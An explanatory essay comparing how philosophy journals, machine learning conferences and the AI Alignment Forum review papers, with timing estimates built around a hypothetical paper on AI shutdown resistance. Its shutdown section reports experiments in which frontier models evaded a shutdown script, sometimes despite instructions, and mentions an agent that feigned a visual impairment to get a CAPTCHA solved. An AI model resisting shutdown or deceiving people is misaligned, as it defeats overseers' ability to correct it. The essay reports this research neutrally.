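# Review speed and anonymity in philosophy journals, machine learning conferences and alignment forums

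## The three kinds of venue and the terms they use

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Much of it is experimental, with researchers training a model, changing something and measuring the result. Some of it consists of *conceptual alignment arguments*, which are about whether or how people can make AI systems act as intended and rest mainly on reasoning and definitions, not on new experiments. Such arguments appear in philosophy journals, at machine learning conferences and on online forums. These venues differ in how long an author waits, who learns the author's name and how much of the judging is visible to readers.

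In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) quotes a very short example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so it has a reason to keep people away from the switch, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. A reader checks this argument by asking whether each step follows and whether a real machine would have such a goal.

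Checking by thought alone is a fairly weak method. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, separates conceptual research from work that people can test by experiment or verify as mathematics. His model cases are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, and he thinks humanity's record of reaching agreement in them is much poorer than in ordinary science. (The division is older than his essay: adamShimi (2021), in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, built a whole post on a similar one.)

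If no measurement can settle whether an argument is good, its author depends on other people to look for flaws, preferably soon enough to fix them. A hiring committee or funder can't redo that work, so it wants a sign that competent people have done it. In *What are philosophy journals for?*, Habgood-Coote (2024) lists six things a publication system might provide: communication, attention, credit, filtering, editing and a lasting record. Quick feedback belongs under communication, and the sign of competent review belongs mostly under credit and filtering. Habgood-Coote complains that would-be reformers usually think about one or two of the six and forget how their proposals affect the rest.

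### A paper about shutdown

Suppose a philosopher finishes a paper on 4 January 2027. Its conclusion is that capable AI agents will tend to resist shutdown, and it has two main premises.

One comes from decision theory, the formal study of choice, where Thornley proved a theorem of the kind the author needs. An agent has a shutdown button and three options. If it leaves the button alone, it expects someone to press it with probability *g*. Trying to prevent the pressing lowers that probability to *f*, and trying to cause it raises the probability to *h*. The agent's choice affects nothing else. If the agent expects prospect *U* with the button unpressed and prospect *P* with it pressed, prevention shifts probability *g* − *f* from *P* to *U*. An agent that prefers *U* will therefore try to prevent the pressing, and an agent that prefers *P* will try to cause it. The proof also assumes, among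 other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it doesn't mind tampering with the button as such. A second theorem suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one prospect to the other.

The other premise is that some current models already resist shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time, according to Thorstad's summary in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Some models interfered up to 97% of the time even when explicitly told not to. Researchers disagree about what this means. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation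 or Instruction Ambiguity?*, found that the resistance vanished once the prompt made clear that compliance with shutdown took priority over the task, and they suspect unclear instructions more than a drive to survive. Thorstad adds that the experiment covers a single task with no serious harm at stake, and that Grok 4 accounts for most of the resistance.

This second premise is a *model-dependent premise*, meaning its truth depends on the design or behaviour of particular AI systems. A new model can falsify or strengthen it while the paper is under review. A new model can't falsify the theorem, but it can undermine the author's use of it, because the theorem applies only to agents that meet its conditions, and whether real systems meet them depends on the systems. Thorstad raises this problem with the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it has found on a walk but drops it when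 he asks. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when told to.

Thornley's paper is a real example of this mixture. It combines theorems with a long footnote on the language models of 2022 and 2023, including an agent that pretended to have a visual impairment so that a human would solve a CAPTCHA for it.

### Philosophy journals

Philosophy journals began in print, and they still limit pages. The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* (BJPS) limits submissions to 24 pages and sets a higher bar for short discussion notes, partly to save space. It warns authors that an accepted paper will not appear in print for a long time. Submissions have risen while the acceptance rate has stayed about the same, so more papers are waiting for production. The editors chose this delay over pausing acceptances, which would hurt philosophers early in their careers,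 or raising the journal's price, which would hurt poorer readers. Habgood-Coote notes that referees are scarce too.

At BJPS the author submits a paper with all identifying information removed. The office checks the anonymity and the length, and then the chief editors each read the paper and discuss it at a fortnightly meeting. They may give it a *desk rejection*, which is a rejection by the editors before any outside referee reads the paper. This takes between two and four editors, and the author gets no comments. Otherwise the paper goes to an associate editor, who can still recommend a desk rejection or look for at least two referees, sometimes sending twenty or more invitations. The referees give their advice in reports, the associate editor writes a recommendation, and the chief editors decide at another meeting.

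Instead of accepting or rejecting a paper, a journal may ask the author to *revise and resubmit*, which means it will consider a changed version but does not promise to accept it. BJPS allows twelve weeks for major changes and six for minor ones. The new version may go to referees who never saw the old one, and the editors sometimes reject a paper after several rounds. Throughout this process the author is bound by *exclusive submission*, the rule that a paper may be under review at only one venue at a time, so an author whose paper is rejected has to start the review process again at another venue.

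Journals and conferences also differ in whose identities they hide. In *single-anonymous refereeing*, the referees know who the author is, but the author does not know who the referees are. The 2026 Creative AI track at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, uses this system and asks for artists' names and biographies. In *double-anonymous refereeing*, authors and referees do not know each other's identities. The journal *Philosophy of Science* uses this system, according to its *Review process* page. BJPS uses *triple-anonymous refereeing*, which its editors call triple-masked review. The deciding editors do not know the author's identity either, so authors must not email them with questions about a submission.

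The public can't read a paper until it is accepted, unless the author posts it elsewhere. BJPS then puts the final draft online within a few weeks, with a permanent identifier, and the paper counts as published for hiring and funding. Readers learn that the paper passed review, but little about what the referees doubted. The organisers of a planned journal called Alignment complain that confidential review reduces a great deal of expert work to a single accept-or-reject decision.

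### Machine learning conferences

A conference plans its review schedule around a fixed meeting date. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is holding its fortieth annual meeting in December 2026 in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris. Full papers were due on 6 May, and authors heard the outcome on 24 September. Thousands of people work to the same timetable, and the organisers can require submitting authors to review. The Alignment organisers acknowledge that fixed deadlines make everyone faster but suspect they also make reviewing sloppier.

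The NeurIPS (2026) main-track handbook describes a double-anonymous process. Reviewers write reports, and an area chair, a researcher responsible for a group of papers, runs the discussion and writes a summary judgement. Area chairs and senior area chairs then make the initial decisions together. The author can answer each review in up to 10,000 characters but cannot submit a revised paper during the process, so there is no equivalent of revise and resubmit. If the shutdown paper needed two months of revision, its author would have to accept a rejection and submit it again for a later deadline.

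NeurIPS discloses more of its review process than most journals do. For accepted papers, it publishes the reviews, the area chair's summary and the exchange with the authors, and hides only the reviewers' and chairs' names. If a paper is rejected, its authors have two weeks to choose whether to make these records public.

Most papers at such a conference report a new method or result. A *position paper* argues for a view instead, and NeurIPS (2026) has a separate track for these that explicitly accepts reasoning as a form of support. The shutdown paper would fit this track after some revision. The track requires a view about what should be done, stated in the title, but the author predicts what agents will do. The title "Developers Should Not Assume That Capable Agents Will Accept Shutdown" would meet the requirement. The main text would also have to be cut to nine pages, and the claims about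 current models would need grounding in technical research.

Journal articles and NeurIPS papers are both *archival publications*, meaning that they count as the permanent version of record and the same work can't be published in another journal or conference. Many workshops are non-archival, so authors can publish the work elsewhere afterwards. NeurIPS has its own form of exclusive submission, under which authors can't send a paper to another archival venue while NeurIPS is reviewing it. The shutdown paper therefore can't be submitted to BJPS and NeurIPS at the same time to see which replies first.

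Neither venue forbids a *preprint*, a version posted publicly before, or independently of, refereeing. Both attach some cautions about anonymity.

### The Alignment Forum

The AI Alignment Forum is a website for research discussion, built by the team behind LessWrong, an older discussion site where AI is a major topic. According to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry, the site replaced a smaller forum from around 2015, and its test version dates from 10 July 2018. *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018) dates the official launch to 29 October 2018.

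The founders of the AI Alignment Forum wrote in its founding FAQ that their first priority was averting catastrophe from unaligned AI. To that end, they wanted a single place where established researchers could talk and new ones could learn. They wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal, but an online forum seemed more promising because it allowed "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". The forum welcomed conceptual work from the beginning. When the founders asked 34 people invited to the test version how often they wanted to see various kinds of post, new theoretical alignment research scored highest, at 4.4 out of 5.

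A later FAQ, the AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, puts "peer review" in quotation marks and defines it as distributed rating of quality, which in practice means votes and comments from whoever chooses to take part. About 50 to 100 members can post without any check. Anyone else can submit a post and wait perhaps a few days for a decision, or publish on LessWrong and hope that a member or administrator promotes it to the Forum. A post that nobody promotes stays on LessWrong, where anyone can read it.

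Readers see the author's account name, the text and the objections underneath while the argument is still going on. This probably does not amount to a certificate. The Alignment organisers, who have a rival venue to promote, say that deep expert review on forums is rare except for the most popular posts, and that universities treat it as informal. Promotion does show that at least one person trusted by the Forum thought the post belonged there, but a hiring committee in a philosophy department would probably not know that.

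### Three clocks

People who call a venue slow may mean different things. *Time to first public reading* runs until a stranger can read the argument. *Time to a decision* runs until the editors or chairs finally accept or reject the paper. *Time to formal publication* runs until the archival version appears. For the shutdown paper, all three start on 4 January 2027, the day the author finishes it.

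A venue's own figures may start later and stop sooner. *Philosophy of Science*, for example, measures the time from submission to first decision, which can be a revise and resubmit with months of work still ahead. The publication date is also ambiguous at journals like BJPS, where the online and print versions can come out far apart. It makes sense to use the online date, since the paper counts as published from then.

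The order of events also varies. If an author sends a paper to a journal and doesn't post it anywhere, the journal makes its decision first, and readers see the paper only when it is formally published. If the author posts a preprint, readers can see the paper before the decision. A paper posted on the Forum has readers almost immediately, and any promotion from LessWrong comes afterwards. It is never formally published unless the author also submits it elsewhere.

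The dates attached to a paper can be far apart even when publication goes smoothly, as they are for Thornley's paper. He posted the preprint on 7 March 2024. *Philosophical Studies* accepted the paper on 8 April and put it online on 19 June, fifteen weeks after the preprint. The journal printed no submission date, so an outsider can't work out how long the decision took. The article is in the 2025 volume, so a reader who dates the argument by volume will place it a year later than the preprint.

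## How long a philosophy journal takes when papers go to one journal at a time

Thornley's wait for a decision is unknown, but many philosophy journals publish their averages, and thousands of authors have reported their own waits. In most of these figures, the first decision on a refereed paper comes between two and four months after submission. Philosophers who complain of waiting for years are probably adding up their waits at several journals, because they can submit a paper to only one journal at a time.

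### Where the time goes at BJPS

The editors' own reading is quick. Because the chief editors of BJPS meet every two weeks, an author whose paper they don't want usually hears within about fourteen days, or a little later around Christmas. In 2024 the average desk rejection at BJPS took 13 days. (The 2024 figures came out in August 2025 and were still the newest set in BJPS's *Editorial Statistics* in March 2026.)

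The search for referees is much less predictable. The associate editor invites two people and replaces anyone who declines or doesn't answer within seven days. The wait is that long because people object to having fewer than five working days to decide. BJPS warns that the search can take weeks or even months for papers that need twenty or more invitations. If twenty invitations went out in pairs and everybody ignored them, ten weeks would pass before any referee had opened the paper.

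In 2024 BJPS editors sent an average of six referee invitations per paper. They sent 1,471 invitations to 935 people, and 598 (about 41%) were accepted. Dividing 1,471 by six suggests that around 245 papers went to referees, including any revised versions that were sent out again. The journal received 607 submissions that year, so it probably rejected more than half of them without sending them to referees.

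Referees agree to report within four weeks. The editors chase late referees but can't force them to report, and the average report in 2024 took 32 days. The second report arrived an average of 50 days after the first invitation. That leaves at most about 18 days for finding a typical referee, so a normal search takes less time than waiting for the reports.

If the reports and the associate editor's recommendation arrive just after a fortnightly meeting, the paper waits for the next one. Sometimes the chief editors find a report inadequate and ask for another referee, which sends the paper back to the invitation stage. Emailing to ask about a paper's progress won't speed up the process.

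BJPS took 71 days on average to reject a paper with referee reports, 78 to request major revisions, 63 to request minor revisions and 39 to accept. About 50 of the 71 days went on finding referees and waiting for their reports, and the remaining three weeks covered everything the editors did. This fits the editors' claim that delays inside the journal are rare.

BJPS also reports an overall average of 42 days, but hardly any author should expect a wait close to that, because the average combines a large group of papers that came back in two weeks with a smaller group that took ten or eleven weeks. The average has ranged from 37 days (in 2018 and 2019) to 51 days (in 2023), and it has not risen and fallen with the number of submissions. In 2020 the journal received a record 706 papers and averaged 45 days, while in 2022 it received only 501 and averaged 50. The supply of willing referees probably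 affects the average more than the number of submissions does.

### Figures from other journals and from authors

BJPS is only one journal, and a fairly well-organised one. The Philosophy Journal Insight Project, a directory of journal practices, ran a wider survey covering 2023 (PJIP 2024). Seventeen journals answered its questions, and the project collected figures for others from their websites. On average, the journals took 14.2 days to desk reject a paper, 94.7 days to complete an external review, and 91 days to publish a paper after accepting it.

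These averages come from different sets of journals, with 20 supplying the figure for desk rejection, 27 for external review and 26 for publication. Each journal counts equally, whatever its size. PJIP pointed out in *Philosophy Journal Statistics Pages* (2024) that journals published by Springer give the median review time, while most others give the mean. A few papers stuck for a year will raise a mean but have little effect on a median. Journals that keep good records and publish them may also well be faster than those that don't.

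Still, the survey roughly agrees with BJPS. Referees accepted 44% of invitations at the 13 journals that had counted them, and the wait for a refereed verdict is a few weeks longer than at BJPS, not several times longer. Some journals do better. The *Journal of the History of Philosophy* reports 62 days on average from submission to final decision, although it counts a revised paper as a new submission, which keeps the number down. *Political Philosophy*, which an editorial team started after falling out with the publisher Wiley, made 99% of its decisions within three months in 2024, as its editor reported in Daily Nous' *The First Year of Political Philosophy (the Journal)*. (Daily Nous is a news site for the philosophy profession.)

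In 2009, Andy Cullison set up a website where philosophers can log their experiences with journals. The American Philosophical Association (APA) now runs these surveys. Sam Andrews, who directs PJIP, analysed the responses for the Blog of the APA in *Insights from the American Philosophical Association's Journal Surveys Project*. He first had to remove errors, including about 280 entries that gave a response time of zero and one that gave 2,911 months. That left 8,512 usable entries, and he concentrated on the 1,568 from the most recent five years.

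In that group, the average wait for a first verdict was 3.22 months. 55.3% of authors heard within three months, and 14.9% waited more than six. Averages differed widely between journals, with *Ergo* at 1.47 months and *Pacific Philosophical Quarterly* at 7.05, the latter mostly because of a very slow 2021. The overall average includes desk rejections, so refereed papers presumably wait longer.

Nobody checks these entries, and the authors who choose to report may not be typical. In the APA Journal Surveys' entry for the *Journal of Philosophy*, authors report an acceptance rate of 21.55%, while the journal's own figure for spring 2024 was 1.6%. Authors are probably keener to report a success than a failure. It is harder to guess whether the reported waiting times are too long or too short, since a very long delay may also prompt an author to report. Andrews recommends using the surveys to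 compare journals' speeds, not to predict the wait in months.

The APA Journal Surveys also show how much response times vary within one journal. *Philosophical Studies*, where Thornley published, has 743 first verdicts in the surveys, with an average response time of 4.2 months. In December 2025 an author reported a rejection after 0.1 months, or about three days. In February 2026 another reported a rejection after 18.6 months, with two referees.

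### One acceptance at the *Journal of Philosophy*

The *Journal of Philosophy* received 403 papers in the first half of 2025 and accepted one of them, according to Daily Nous' *Philosophy's Journal Problem Captured in One Number?* (2025). It desk rejected 192 in an average of 17 days, rejected 63 with comments in an average of 77 days, and asked nine authors to revise and resubmit after an average of 90 days. Another 30 papers had been withdrawn or had failed an initial check, and 108 were still in progress.

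The site soon added a correction. The "1" counted only papers both submitted and accepted between January and July. The most selective journals almost never accept a paper without asking for changes, and changes take months, so a number close to zero is to be expected. Alyssa Timin, the journal's managing editor, counted about 25 acceptances in 2025 by the time of the discussion. Authors had submitted 20 of those papers in 2024 and only three in 2025.

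The waiting times in the same report cover only papers that had a verdict by 1 July. A paper that arrived in January and was still with referees in July had waited almost six months, but it isn't included in the 77-day average. Since 108 of the 403 papers were undecided, the true averages must have ended up higher, perhaps much higher.

The safer method is to take all the papers from one year and wait until nearly all of them have an answer. The philosopher David Wallace, commenting at Daily Nous, pointed to the journal *Ethics*, which received 510 papers in 2022. By April 2024 it had dealt with all but one of them and accepted 10, or 2%. This method gives a reliable acceptance rate, but only after more than a year, so an author can't learn much from it about how the journal is doing now.

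The *Journal of Philosophy* seems to have become faster. In spring 2024 it averaged 47 days for a rejection without comments, 127 for a rejection with comments and 142 for a revise and resubmit. By then only 2.9% of the papers were undecided, so these averages include slow cases that the 2025 averages leave out, which makes 2025 look faster by comparison. But that can't easily explain the drop from 47 days to 17 for rejections without comments. Timin also described changes to the journal's process. The editors now rule out more papers at the start, she often has two invitations to referees out at once, staff research possible referees, and the editors try to decide every week on whatever is ready. Wallace thought that sending more invitations had a drawback, because the extra people fit the paper less well and find it easier to refuse when they know others have been asked.

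Timin told a student who asked about fast-moving subjects that "at this time we're not ideally suited to fast-paced debates". Her answer applies to papers that depend on how current AI models behave.

### Sending the shutdown paper to three journals

The paper about shutdown is ready on 4 January 2027. Suppose the first journal desk-rejects it, the second rejects it after refereeing, and the third publishes it. This is moderately lucky for a good paper. BJPS gives times for each type of decision, so this estimate uses its 2024 averages for all three journals. The time from acceptance to publication is the PJIP average. The author's 90 days for major revisions are an assumption, slightly longer than the twelve weeks BJPS allows.

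| Step | Days | Total so far | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal A desk rejects the paper | 13 | 13 | 17 January 2027 |
| Journal B rejects it with reports | 71 | 84 | 29 March 2027 |
| Journal C asks for major revisions | 78 | 162 | 15 June 2027 |
| The author revises | 90 | 252 | 13 September 2027 |
| Journal C asks for minor revisions | 63 | 315 | 15 November 2027 |
| Journal C accepts the paper | 39 | 354 | 24 December 2027 |
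| Journal C publishes it | 91 | 445 | 24 March 2028 |

The paper receives a final decision after just under a year and is formally published after almost fifteen months. Without a preprint, the public can't read it until publication in March 2028. Of the 445 days, the journals take 264 to reach their decisions, the author takes 90 to make revisions, and production takes 91.

Several of these assumptions are optimistic. The author resubmits the paper on the day each rejection arrives and makes the minor revisions instantly, although BJPS allows six weeks for them. An author would want at least a few weeks to respond to the reports from journal B. But BJPS puts accepted drafts online within weeks, which would save a couple of months at the end.

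The table also assumes that the revised paper is accepted, which is likely but not certain. Authors told the APA Journal Surveys that *Philosophical Studies* had accepted 106 of 131 revised or conditionally accepted papers and rejected the other 25. If journal C rejected the paper in November instead of asking for minor changes, the author would have spent 231 days there and would have to start again with a fourth journal.

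Two more rejections with reports, at the PJIP average of 94.7 days each, bring the total to 634 days, or about 21 months, and move publication to late September 2028. A third at the same average brings the total to 729 days, almost exactly two years. With only the two extra rejections, at BJPS's speed of 71 days each, the total would be 587 days, or about 19 months.

One round of refereeing normally takes months, and even the worst recent cases fall short of two years, so "multi-year review" is a misleading name. In October 2026 an author wrote to The Philosophers' Cocoon, in *Delays at “Mind and Language”?* (2026), about a paper that had been with *Mind and Language* for 18 months, the last seven of them after the referees had finished. That is an outlier, and the author was asking whether anybody else had seen anything like it. A paper that takes two or three years to be accepted has usually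 been through four or five journals. Faster referees would shorten each round but wouldn't reduce the number of rounds.

### A rule of thumb and its limits

An author who wants a quick estimate can divide the average number of days per attempt by the chance of acceptance:

expected wait ≈ days per attempt ÷ chance of acceptance

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, an author needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so the estimated total time is the time per attempt divided by *p*. BJPS's 42 days and 10% acceptance rate give 420 days. PJIP's 94.7 days for external review and average acceptance rate of 21.1% give 449 days. Both are close to the 445 days in the example, but partly by luck, since the calculation leaves out revision and production.

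The estimate is only an average. Even if every attempt has a 10% chance of acceptance, about 35% of papers will still be unaccepted after ten attempts. The rule also doesn't work for the most selective journals. At the 2% acceptance rate of *Ethics*, a paper would need fifty attempts on average, which is more than the number of comparable journals.

The more serious problem is that a paper's chances at different journals aren't independent, because it has the same strengths and weaknesses each time. If half of all papers have an 18% chance at every journal and the other half have a 2% chance, the average is still 10%, and the rule still gives 420 days. But the stronger papers need between five and six attempts on average, or about 233 days, while the weaker ones need fifty, or nearly six years. The average over both groups is more than three years. Hardly anyone would wait that long. Authors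 would give up on the weaker papers, which would then be missing from any statistics about published work.

For the same reason, a rejection is evidence that a paper is one of the weak ones. In this imaginary population, an author who doesn't know which kind of paper she has written starts with a 10% chance of acceptance. After five rejections, her chance at the next journal is below 7%.

The formula can also overestimate the wait, because authors improve their papers between attempts, especially when they have referees' reports to work from, and usually start with the most selective journals and work downwards. An author can't know in advance which way it will err, so it is more useful for comparing journals than for predicting an acceptance date.

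### Yearly caps and closed periods

The calculation so far assumes that each journal will consider the paper, but some of the best-known ones now limit submissions. In *Limits on article submissions during a specified time period?*, readers of the philosophy blog Leiter Reports compared the rules. *Mind* and *Philosophical Review* allow a corresponding author one submission in any twelve months. The *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* allows two a year, one at a time, and *Faith and Philosophy* allows two per calendar year. The readers knew of no such cap at *Noûs* or *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, but both journals close to new papers for part of the year.

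A cap delays people who write a lot, but not an author with a single paper, since a journal that has rejected a paper won't normally reconsider it anyway. The shutdown paper couldn't go to *Mind* until December 2027 if its author had sent the journal something else in December 2026, even if that submission was desk-rejected two weeks later.

The readers of Leiter Reports mostly accepted the caps. One of them, Jonathan Mitchell, thought they let editors work through a backlog and keep waits reasonable, and others thought they would discourage speculative submissions. Another reader supported the caps despite having just received a desk rejection for a paper that several other journals had sent to referees, but said that one editor's bad day could now delay an author by a year. The sharpest criticism was that leading journals should expand to handle the papers they receive, and that turning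 authors away is a disservice to the profession.

Journals can also delay papers by closing to submissions. The *Journal of Philosophy* stopped taking new submissions on 16 January 2026 and expected to reopen on 17 August, seven months later. If the shutdown paper had been ready on 4 January 2026, its author would have had twelve days to submit it. The journal closed because it had a queue of accepted papers waiting to appear and publishes only about thirty a year. Closing shortens the wait for authors whose papers have already been accepted, but lengthens it for those still seeking an acceptance. The journal's average days to decision doesn't include this delay, because it is counted from the day a paper arrives.

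### Papers written by AI

AI-generated submissions give editors a new reason to ration. In October 2026, Weinberg (2026), the editor of Daily Nous, reported in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession’s Response to the Use of AI in Research* that such submissions had flooded some philosophy journals and that some referees were handing in AI-written reports. Udo Schuklenk, an editor of *Bioethics*, described a double-digit batch of AI-generated papers in an editorial quoted in Daily Nous' *A Scene from the AI Flooding of Academic Journals*. The papers made little sense, and their authors often gave false university affiliations. He suspected that somebody was testing the journal's ability to detect them.

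An editor can reject papers like these in minutes. Competent AI-written papers take longer because they reach a referee. One referee in a Daily Nous discussion, *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), estimated that about half of the AI-written papers argue that AI has built-in limitations and so can't be a knower or give testimony. An honest paper about AI, such as the shutdown paper, would therefore reach an editor who may already have seen several machine-written papers on neighbouring topics that month, and it would compete with them for the same small group of referees.

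The best measurement so far of published papers is Maximilian Noichl's in Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026). Noichl, a researcher at Utrecht University, estimated that about 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance. He ran an open-source detector called MELD, which scores each text, on a sample of 11,957 papers. He chose the score above which a text counts as AI so that the detector would wrongly flag only 1% of papers from 2021 and 2022, almost all of which predate ChatGPT. A false alarm rate of 1% can't produce a result of 12%, so the increase is real, but its size is less certain because a different detector or threshold would give a different number.

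The 12% also includes very different uses of AI, because Noichl looked for any text that a model had written or processed. A philosopher who writes in Portuguese and has a model translate the paper may count alongside one who had a model write the paper from a single prompt. The figure doesn't estimate what share of submissions are machine-written. That share determines the editors' workload, and it could be much higher if editors catch most of those papers.

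Nobody has yet shown how much this has lengthened the wait for a verdict. The newest BJPS statistics describe 2024 and PJIP's describe 2023, before the flood that Weinberg reports. Bad papers needn't delay good ones much if editors reject the bad ones at the desk. But good papers would wait longer if editors became so busy that the first reading took two months instead of two weeks, or if referees grew tired of being asked to review.

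Journals are still working out their rules on AI. According to Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy*, the journal *Ethics* decided that an AI tool can't be an author or co-author, that human authors are responsible for every claim and citation, and that it may ban people who break the policy. By contrast, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article written mostly by AI in August 2026 to start a debate about what journals should do (Linacre 2026, *Philosophically speaking*).

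### Why only one journal at a time

If the author could have sent the shutdown paper to journals A, B and C on the same day, the request for major revisions would have arrived on day 78 instead of day 162, and publication would have come twelve weeks earlier. The time saved would be much greater for a paper with more rejections. But the *Journal of Philosophy*, like nearly all philosophy journals, refuses simultaneous submissions.

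The main reason for requiring authors to submit to one journal at a time is to save referees' time. Izunobi (2024) gives a typical defence in *On the Thorny Issue of Single Submission*. Suppose an author sends a paper to three journals, each of which spends 90 days on it, and two of them accept. The author can publish in only one, so the referees and editors at the other journal that accepted it have wasted time they could have spent on a different paper. Izunobi, a chemist, also worries that some authors would publish the same work twice.

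Critics reply that journals already waste referees' work. The Scholarly Kitchen (2021), a blog about academic publishing, gives the hypothetical example of two chief editors who discover that they have the same paper and indignantly reject it to protect their reviewers. Yet journals reject between 60% and 90% of submissions. When they reject a paper after review, the reports go to the author and into an archive where no other journal will see them, so the next journal commissions new ones.

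Submitting to one journal at a time saves a bit less than a quarter of the refereeing, on a rough estimate. By the count above, about a quarter of the papers that reach referees at BJPS are accepted. Suppose a paper has that chance at each of three journals. Sending it to all three at once uses three sets of reports. Sending it to one at a time uses 2.3 sets on average, because the author stops after an acceptance. The saving is worth having when more than half of all invitations to referee fail, but it is smaller than defenders of the rule tend to suggest, and it shrinks as the chance of acceptance falls.

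This estimate leaves out how authors would behave without the rule, which is probably the best argument for keeping it. If a rejection from *Mind* no longer delayed a paper by three months, its author would have less reason to consider whether it was good enough for *Mind*, and might as well send it there and to nine other journals at once. Authors also could not use the first journal's reports to improve the paper before other referees saw it, so ten people might all find the same mistake.

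American law journals let authors send the same article to dozens of them at once. Most of these journals, including the most prestigious, have student editors and no peer review. Manley argues that the editors receive so many articles that they fall back on authors' credentials to choose between them. Authors also "trade up", using an offer from one journal to get a quick answer from a better one. Izunobi adds that lesser-known journals may assess an article promptly and carefully and then lose it. If philosophy journals allowed simultaneous submission, they would be somewhat protected from relying on credentials, since many hide the author's name from editors, but they have far fewer people to read submissions.

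Philosophers have long discussed softer versions. Contributors to Leiter Reports (2008) considered letting an author submit to a second journal once the first had missed a deadline. The objection was that this punishes the second journal, which has not been slow and may have a paper refereed only for the first journal to publish it. One contributor noted that the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* already accepted simultaneous submissions if authors declared them. It apparently still does, according to its Duotrope listing. But an author can use this policy only if the other journal also accepts simultaneous submissions.

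The most developed recent proposal, Manley's *Simultaneous submissions without simultaneous peer review* (2025), would let an author send a paper to several journals at once. The editors read it and say whether they are interested, but they may not send it to referees yet. The author then picks one of the interested journals and grants it an "exclusive option", an idea borrowed from law and finance. This gives the journal the sole right to review the paper, and eventually to publish it, for a specified time, so it can't hold the paper indefinitely. Journals could offer this alongside ordinary submission.

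The time saved on the shutdown paper depends on the author's guess about which journal to choose. Journal A would reject it within about two weeks, and B and C would both be interested. If she picks C, the request for revisions arrives on day 78, and she saves the full twelve weeks. If she picks B, she gets the same rejection with reports on day 71, then has to go to C, and saves only the 13 days she would have spent at A. The option lets an author collect desk rejections in parallel, but these are already the quickest part of the system. It would help more with journals that take months to desk-reject a paper.

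Manley also considers the objections that editors would have more work and that authors might cheat, for instance by granting the "exclusive" right twice. The workload seems the harder problem, because every paper would go to several editors at once, just as editors are receiving more AI-generated text.

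## How long a machine learning conference takes

The large machine learning conferences, unlike journals, announce their decision date before anyone submits. In their latest calendars, that date falls between 82 and 141 days after the paper deadline. But each conference rejects most of the papers it receives, and resubmitting means waiting for another deadline, so getting a paper accepted can still take more than a year.

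### One NeurIPS cycle by date

In 2025 NeurIPS took abstracts until 11 May and full papers until 15 May, and reviewing began on 29 May. Authors received decisions on 18 September, 126 days after the paper deadline. Final versions were due on 23 October, and the conference opened in San Diego on 2 December. In 2026 the paper deadline was nine days earlier and the decision date six days later, so the wait between them was 141 days.

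| Stage of NeurIPS 2026 | Date | Days after the paper deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract due | 4 May | – |
| Full paper due | 6 May | 0 |
| Authors receive the reviews | 22 July | 77 |
| Authors, reviewers and area chairs discuss | 27 July to 3 August | 82 to 89 |
| Reviewers and area chairs discuss alone | 3 to 10 August | 89 to 96 |
| Authors hear the decision | 24 September | 141 |
| Final version due | 6 November | 184 |
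| Main conference opens in Sydney | 8 December | 216 |

(NeurIPS lists the November date under its datasets track. In 2025 that track and the main one had the same date for final versions.)

Authors wait eleven weeks for the reviews and then have a week to discuss them. After 10 August they wait another 45 days while the chairs settle the decisions. A technical fault on 23 July 2026 led NeurIPS (2026) to take all the reviews offline and release them again, but authors still received their decisions on 24 September.

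The chairs can't delay decisions very long because they have booked halls for a fixed date, and accepted authors need time to buy flights and apply for visas. A journal referee who stops answering delays only one paper, but a conference has to announce thousands of decisions on the same day, so the chairs find an emergency reviewer or decide based on the reviews they have. They also have no time to let authors revise and resubmit.

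Keeping to this schedule limits authors' chances to reply. In 2025 some authors asked why they couldn't respond when an area chair raised an objection that no reviewer had made. In NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the chairs replied that a fair right of reply would add weeks and "derail conference planning due to fixed timeframes". They wrote that everyone's time had been limited and that they couldn't reopen decisions as if there had been no time limits. They also said that lack of space had played almost no part in their decisions, since they accepted fewer papers than the venue could hold.

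That is a reasonable answer for a conference of this size. But an area chair could misread the theorem in the shutdown paper, and the author would find out on decision day, when a two-line explanation could no longer help.

### The next deadlines for the shutdown paper

An author would normally also consider the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The shutdown paper is ready on 4 January 2027, shortly before ICML's deadlines of 14 January for abstracts and 22 January for papers. ICML plans to announce decisions on 3 May. The paper is too late for ICLR 2027, which took submissions until 25 September 2026 and announces decisions on 16 December.

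The later rows of this table are based on the assumptions that each conference repeats its latest calendar and that a paper has a one-in-four chance of acceptance at every attempt. That chance is close to the 2025 acceptance rate for the NeurIPS main track, which was 24.52%.

| Attempt | Paper due | Decision | Days since 4 January 2027 | Chance of an acceptance by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2027 | 22 January 2027 | 3 May 2027 | 119 | 25% |
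| NeurIPS 2027 | 6 May 2027 | 24 September 2027 | 263 | 44% |
| ICLR 2028 | 25 September 2027 | 16 December 2027 | 346 | 58% |
| ICML 2028 | 22 January 2028 | 3 May 2028 | 485 | 68% |

If the paper is rejected twice and accepted on the third attempt, its author learns of the acceptance on 16 December 2027. That is eight days earlier than in the journal example, where the paper was also rejected twice and then accepted on 24 December.

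With a one-in-four chance, an author needs four attempts on average. The first answer comes after 119 days, and each further attempt adds about 122 days, a third of a year:

expected wait ≈ 119 + 3 × 122 = 485 days

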